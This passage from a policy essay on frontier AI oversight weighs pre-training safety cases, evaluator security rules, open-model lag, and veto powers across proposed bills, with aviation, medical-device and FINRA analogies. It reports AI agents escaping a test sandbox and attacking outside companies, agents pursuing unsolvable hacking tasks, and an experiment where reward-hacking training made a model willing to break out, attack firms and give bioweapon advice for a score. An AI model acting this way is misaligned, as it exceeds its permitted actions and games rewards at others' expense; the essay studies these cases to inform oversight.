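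Inspectors could also work inside the company all year. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether California should require this at the leading developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An inspector inside OpenAI might have seen the warning signs in May. OpenAI's own staff saw some of them, so the inspector would also have needed to understand them and have the authority to stop the work.

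### Checks before training

Some of the trouble at OpenAI began during training, before there was a finished model to inspect. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for large training runs. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. *Certified Safe*, the government approval plan described earlier, would have an agency decide whether training could begin.

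Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a safety case at this stage has to rely on predictions and on the developer's precautions. OpenAI had tested the sandbox that was meant to isolate its agents, but the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. A safety case written in April would probably have described the sandbox as secure. Examiners should also ask what the developer will do if its main barrier fails. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An examiner could use an unannounced drill to test whether staff do this.

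Examiners could also inspect the tasks a developer plans to train its model on. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including some that rewarded cheating. As an experiment, it later trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other companies, and to give advice on making biological weapons if that would earn a good score. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree.

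The company ran this experiment itself, without involving real systems, but it suggests that bad training tasks can give some warning of bad behaviour. Checking every task would be difficult. Anthropic's reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of new tasks in the spring and sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so outside examiners would probably have to check a sample.

### Security standards for evaluators

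Within about five weeks of discovering its incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to adopt stricter practices. Tests should normally have no internet connection, and the evaluator should verify this each time. Before the real test, the evaluator should have the model try to escape under close supervision. The instructions must state which systems the model may attack, and a monitor must end the test if the model goes beyond those systems.

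Evaluators should also confirm that each task is possible, because agents that can't succeed honestly may keep looking for another way. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were attempting ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

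Anthropic acted much faster than a legislature would have, which shows an advantage of private governance. But Irregular worked for at least four developers, and an evaluator with that many clients could end up with four sets of rules. A government that licensed evaluators could impose one minimum standard on all of them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests a useful addition, a record of how the evaluator set up each test. Clients could then find out later whether a newly discovered fault had affected their results.

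The law could require evaluators to report accidents to the government as well as to their clients. Irregular treated the break-ins at the four companies as a single issue and notified the developers in late July. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the developers then informed the public separately over seven weeks. A common reporting deadline would have stopped each company from deciding for itself whether its case was serious enough to mention.

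Stricter containment can make a test less realistic. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, and AISI both argue that the best way to test some models may be with controlled internet access, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. A complete ban on internet access could therefore leave dangerous abilities undetected. Lahav also blamed time pressure for Irregular's mistake, which is a reason for caution about laws that give examiners only 30 days, since rushed examiners may skip safety precautions.

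### What approval is worth if open models follow

Nobody can recall published weights, so a veto or the loss of a certificate after release would come too late. Approval could stop an American developer from publishing dangerous weights, but a foreign developer might publish a similar model a few months later. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities that its agents used against Hugging Face.

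If requiring approval only delays a danger, its value depends on what people can do in the meantime. Suppose an agency blocks a dangerous closed model, and an equally dangerous open model appears L months later. Defenders start work when the agency finds the danger and need D months to make it harmless, and the risk is the same in each of those months. Blocking the closed model then prevents L/D of the harm, or all of it if L is at least D.

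The table applies this to the invented example with a four-month lag. Testing still costs 14.2 in lost benefits.

| Time defenders need | Share of the harm that blocking prevents | Harm prevented by testing if the loss is 1,000 | Harm prevented by testing if the loss is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months or less | All | 16 | 160 |
| 1 year | One third | 5.3 | 53 |
| 3 years | One ninth | 1.8 | 18 |
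| 5 years | One fifteenth | 1.1 | 11 |

With a loss of 1,000, testing is worthwhile only if defenders need less than about four and a half months. With a loss of 10,000, it is worthwhile if they need up to 45 months.

A four-month delay in releasing a model is useful only if people use it to prepare. It can help a lot against hacking, because engineers can repair many vulnerabilities in that time, particularly if they can use the blocked model to find them. It helps much less against a pathogen if the defences require new vaccines and better ventilation, which take years. A short delay therefore prevents a smaller share of the harm where the harm is hardest to reverse, and it is worth imposing in that case mainly because the possible loss is so large.

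The lag could be longer or shorter for a particular danger, since Epoch's figure is an average. Blocking a model might also lengthen the lag, because foreign developers couldn't train their own models on its answers. Wrongly blocking a safe model would do less harm than in the example if an open model soon offered the same benefits.

### Foreign developers and foreign certificates

An American law could require foreign companies to obtain approval before selling their models in the United States, but it would do little to stop an attacker from downloading a model that a foreign company gave away. Foreign governments may have no equivalent rule, or may check for something else. China, for example, mainly examines the content of a model's answers.

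Ball claims that private certification crosses borders more easily than government regulation, and in one sense he is clearly right. Irregular, an Israeli company, tested models for four American developers without a treaty. The British Standards Institution now certifies risk management for AI products using an American government framework and an international standard, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. A developer in almost any country could use the same documents to reassure customers elsewhere.

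A certificate doesn't automatically have legal effect in other countries. The same institution wants to assess high-risk biometric systems under the European Union's AI Act, but until it obtains the necessary designation, it can only help companies prepare for the official assessment. The medical-device audits described earlier count in five countries because the regulators there agreed to accept them.

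A greater problem is that foreign developers who give their models away have little reason to seek certification. They have few paying customers who could insist on it, and they gain little from protection against American lawsuits if American courts can't easily make them pay. Private certification can therefore cover careful companies in many countries and still miss the developer most likely to publish a dangerous model.

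Governments could combine the two approaches by accepting each other's test results while keeping their own power to refuse a model. Compliance would be cheaper because a developer could take one set of tests for several markets. There is some support for common testing. Finland's foreign ministry told Jefferson Public Radio that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. But the statement doesn't oblige them to stop a release, and a developer in a country outside the group could still publish its weights for anyone to download.

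## Private examiners with a government power to stop release

Private examiners could test models and report to a government official or judge with the power to refuse release. Private examiners can pay scarce experts more easily than CAISI can, and a government refusal binds even a developer that would be willing to give up its certificate. But the official or judge may know only what the examiner passes on. The regulatory systems for American aviation and European medical devices both divide the work in roughly this way, and each has had a notorious failure.

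### Boeing and the 737 MAX

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a Boeing airliner, some Boeing employees do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing later made the software much more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn knew only about the weaker version, and they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the plane in 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two flights triggered the software, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

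A House committee reported in 2020 that several of the employees working on the FAA's behalf had known about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software. That delay could have been fatal in flight, but nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the plane only after the second crash, later than most other countries. The power to stop a dangerous product does little good unless officials also have a rule for when to use it.

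An AI evaluator would at least not be the developer's employee. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a licensed verifier to send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. If a change to the model made an earlier favourable finding wrong, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. Both rules address what went wrong at Boeing, though the second works only if the verifier learns about the change.

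### The PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a manufacturer can't sell a high-risk medical device until a private organisation called a notified body has approved it by issuing a certificate. A national authority licenses these bodies, but the manufacturer chooses which one to use and pays it.

TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) from 1997. PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French health officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants ruptured unusually often.

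TÜV said that PIP had deceived it too, and that the rules didn't require it to test the implants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices themselves, but they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. EU law now requires surprise inspections at least once every five years.

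TÜV could already keep the implants off the market by refusing a certificate, so more power wouldn't have helped unless it also examined the implants themselves. An AI evaluator that mainly reviewed a developer's documents could make the same mistake. Anthropic's proposal would give evaluators access to the developer's most capable models, but the review they must publish concerns the developer's own risk report. A law could address this by requiring evaluators to run their own tests and to check that customers receive the same model they tested.

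### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, so they can't choose a more lenient regulator. Member fees fund FINRA. It examines firms and can fine or expel them, while a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals.

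Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wants to copy this arrangement. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security. Its reviews would take place up to 30 days before release and become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were reliable, or by when.

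FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can offend any one of them without endangering its funding. A body funded by about five AI developers could not, so it would need the compulsory levy suggested earlier. FINRA's record is mixed. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his enormous fraud. But the SEC missed it too, despite detailed warnings, so the case doesn't support replacing private examiners with public ones. A court-appointed trustee later recovered most of the money customers had put in, but no comparable recovery would be possible after an epidemic.

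American constitutional law may also require a public authority to make the final decision. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body can't use government power without supervision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, Hassabis's body could test models and recommend refusal, but a federal agency would probably need a chance to review a refusal before it took effect.

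### Who could stop a model

Anthropic turned its June framework into a draft bill and showed it to members of Congress in the autumn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls it an early, private draft. The table compares the bill with the other main plans and with EU law.

| Plan | Who tests | Who may stop a model | On what finding | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
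| Anthropic's June framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, directly or through a court | Any of four listed violations | The developer may release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer and registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of severe harm | The developer may release |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies | Nobody at first, later the body | A failed test | The developer may release at first, but not once a pass is compulsory |
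| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | None | The developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | The developer may release |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The European Commission | A breach of the rules or a serious risk | The developer may release |

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a government office, CAISI, would do the testing and the private developer would decide whether to release, which reverses the usual division of work. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Khan compares this to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. She thinks publicity and liability after the fact could work for most of the blueprint but are weakest against catastrophes, which they can't undo.

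Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The Secretary would first have to let the developer respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could then demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order but would also decide the result. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Developers could be fined $10 million a day for disobeying an order, and wilful disobedience could lead to up to ten years in prison.

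Anthropic's draft would be slower but harder to abuse. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The Commerce Department sent the June directive to Anthropic, so requiring a judge's approval would have protected the company more than excluding other agencies would have.

FRONTIER would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). But officials could still try to restrict a model under another law by giving a different reason. The June letter, for example, relied on export rules, and the department might argue that FRONTIER's limit did not cover a similar order.

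The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For the most capable models, it can demand documents, run its own tests or appoint independent experts to run them. It can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so its power is a veto. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

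### What an authority would have to find

Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act on any of four violations:

1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

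The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it had corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The first three grounds are valuable because officials can prove them without settling how dangerous the model is. The agency could act against a developer that gave its evaluator only three days and incomplete documents, even if the evaluator's report was favourable.

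One optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. If CAISI found that a released model helped users make a pathogen, and a qualified evaluator with plenty of time had missed the danger, CAISI's finding alone wouldn't let the agency stop the model. The restriction would protect developers from officials who invented a danger, but it would make the public depend on an examiner that the developer may have hired, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's employees.

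Anthropic also says that, ideally, a government agency could do the independent evaluator's job. The agency's findings might then count under the fourth violation, in which case the restriction would have very little effect. Lawmakers would do better to let the agency act on its own tests if it published its evidence and a court could review it quickly.

The draft bill is narrower than the June framework. As Baker Botts describes it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. An unqualified evaluator or a missing report would no longer be grounds for blocking a model, and neither would automated research, the fourth danger in the June framework.

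The term "near-term" in Anthropic's draft could matter a lot in court. An evaluator can show that a model helps people make a pathogen, but usually can't show that anyone is about to try. FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which seems to let the Secretary act on an existing danger even if nobody expects an attack soon. A judge who read Anthropic's draft more strictly might wait for evidence of a plot, and by then the attacker could already have the instructions.

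FRONTIER's verifiers would instead ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the calculation in the earlier invented examples and is sensible in principle, but it would require a private company to decide how many future medicines justify a small chance of an epidemic. Voters' elected representatives have a better claim to make that judgement, using evidence from the verifier.

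### When the examiner or the official does nothing

Anthropic's framework doesn't clearly require an evaluator to finish its review before each release. Evaluators would review the developer's latest risk report, which could be up to six months old, and the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed". A dangerous model could therefore reach the public before the agency had any grounds to act. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act avoids this problem by combining private verifiers with a government decision before release. Hassabis's plan would also avoid it once passing the tests became compulsory.

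OpenAI's blueprint lets a developer go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. Khan objects that this would make the test matter least when CAISI is busiest. She suggests either giving CAISI enough money to test every model on time or allowing a limited extension when it falls behind. An extension would be the better safeguard, because even a well-funded office can run into an unexpectedly difficult test.

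A verifier under FRONTIER could also find a serious fault without anyone having to fix it. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it intended to do, and the verifier another week to judge whether that was enough. The July text sets a penalty for not replying, but no specific penalty for replying and changing nothing. Later regulations could require corrections. The verifier would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours only if it judged the danger imminent.

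FRONTIER would protect verifiers from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a verifier that stayed silent about a fault would have little to fear from lawsuits. Some protection is probably necessary, since few organisations would examine frontier models if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. Fathom, which supports the bill, praises verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", but they would be held accountable mainly by the threat of losing their licence. A verifier could keep its licence after a model failed if it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair, which gives it a good reason to report faults even when the developer would prefer to keep them quiet.

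Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Rep. Trahan was rewriting FRONTIER in November and might advance it without Rep. Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The roundup mentions no change to the emergency orders. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill had been pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July and that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November.

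### Companies that write their own rules

A company that cared only about profit would want rules that were expensive for its rivals, did not restrict its own releases, and protected it from lawsuits and stricter state laws. The proposals fit this description to different degrees.

OpenAI's plan would leave the release decision with developers and override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override those laws years before CAISI had working tests to replace them. She adds that whoever defines a dangerous score largely decides what the law requires, so the companies' influence over the tests matters. But OpenAI opposes blanket protection from lawsuits, which a purely selfish company probably wouldn't do.

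Anthropic's June framework goes further against the company's interests. It proposes that obeying the federal rules should give a developer no immunity or presumption in court, and that fines should be based on worldwide revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for a greater power to block models than anything then before Congress would have given. But the company's later draft bill would give officials less freedom to act than FRONTIER, which doesn't require a judge. *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a Bloomberg report republished by The Business Times, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the draft represents the framework's proposals. That is broadly true, but between the two documents the government had shut down Anthropic's models for weeks, and the draft contains the options that would make another such shutdown hardest. Those options would protect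 Anthropic's competitors just as well.

Hassabis proposes that developers pay for the body that tests them and, at first, help design its tests. He wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests, which would reduce the developers' influence. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) emphasised that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. A slowdown would solve the race problem described earlier, but it could preserve the leading developers' advantage, so a public authority should decide when it begins and ends.

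FRONTIER would require a licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which weakens the charge that these rules would crush start-ups. Khan makes a more precise objection, describing audits and tests as a tollbooth that a growing company reaches just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Public money for the company's first evaluation would reduce that burden without exempting a dangerous model.

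The details of who can refuse a release and who writes the tests are therefore the best place to look for self-interest. Axios emphasised the three chief executives' agreement on outside testing, which burdens them relatively little. They disagree about who should make the final decision, and a binding refusal could hurt them far more.

### One finding under four arrangements

Suppose a developer plans to release a model tomorrow, and a rival will launch a similar one in two weeks. An outside evaluator reports that the model, with its safeguards on, guided beginners through several of the hardest steps in making a contagious pathogen. The developer would need six weeks to strengthen the safeguards and repeat the tests. The delay would cost it $76 million, using the earlier figures of $8 million a week before the rival's launch and $15 million a week afterwards.

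| Arrangement | May the developer release tomorrow? | Who must hear about the finding? | When could someone else stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in certification | Yes, without a certificate | Perhaps only the developer | Not under this arrangement |
| Mandatory audit without a veto | Yes | Officials, and perhaps the public | Not under this arrangement |
| Court-ordered veto | Yes, until a judge forbids it | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours | After perhaps ten days |
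| Approval | No | The authorised body | It is already on hold |

Under opt-in certification, the developer loses a certificate worth $40 million if it releases the model anyway, but it avoids the $76 million cost of waiting. That leaves it $36 million ahead, not counting its losses if the model causes an epidemic. If the company is worth $100 billion and would lose everything in an epidemic traced to its model, it should wait whenever it thinks the chance of that is above about 1 in 2,800. So the fear of ruin might be enough to make it wait.

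The public should be more cautious than the company. If the epidemic would cost the world $20 trillion and a six-week delay would cost it $1 billion, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of an epidemic is above 1 in 20,000. When the chance is between that threshold and the company's, the company gains by taking a risk that the public would refuse. Nobody can measure such small chances, and managers who are eager to launch will find it easy to believe that the risk is small enough. The certifier may have signed a confidentiality agreement that prevents it from warning anyone.

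**Under a mandatory audit without a veto,** the result depends on when officials and the public learn the findings. In Illinois, the annual report might arrive months after the release, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. OpenAI's blueprint would be more effective, because the government would test the model before release and the developer would have to publish the findings. Few companies would want to announce that their new model helps people make pathogens and then release it unchanged. But a detailed announcement would also tell attackers which model to use, and a vague one might not alarm customers. A developer willing to accept the bad publicity could still release the model.

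**Under a court-ordered veto,** the evaluator might take the full 72 hours to report, the Commerce Department four days to check the finding and prepare its case, and the judge three days to decide. If the developer has waited to release the model, the order arrives four days before the rival's launch. If it released the model on the first day, the public has had it for more than a week. Switching the model off won't take back instructions that users have saved or weights that the developer has published.

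Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so ten days may be too pessimistic. But the developer's experts would argue that textbooks contain the same information, and a careful judge might want time to hear both sides. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on the third day, and it would last 45 days, just long enough to cover the six weeks of repairs. Congress could also add an automatic pause to the court procedure. Once an evaluator reported an imminent danger, the developer would have to wait ten days unless a judge allowed an earlier release. This would be a form of government approval, limited to ten days and to models that an evaluator had reported as an imminent danger.

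Under approval, the model stays in the laboratory without anyone having to act quickly. The developer loses $76 million, or less if the rival's model fails the same tests. If the evaluator was wrong, the developer and its customers lose six weeks for nothing. Such mistakes would be common, since three out of four blocked models in the earlier invented example were safe. The agency should therefore offer a quick second test by another team.

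Approval also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to the developer. Under opt-in certification, an evaluator that missed the danger would be worth at most $40 million, the value of the certificate. Under approval, it would save the developer the whole $76 million. If the developer chose its own evaluator, it would have more reason to pick one that was unlikely to find anything, and the agency might never see the warning. The agency should therefore choose the evaluator.
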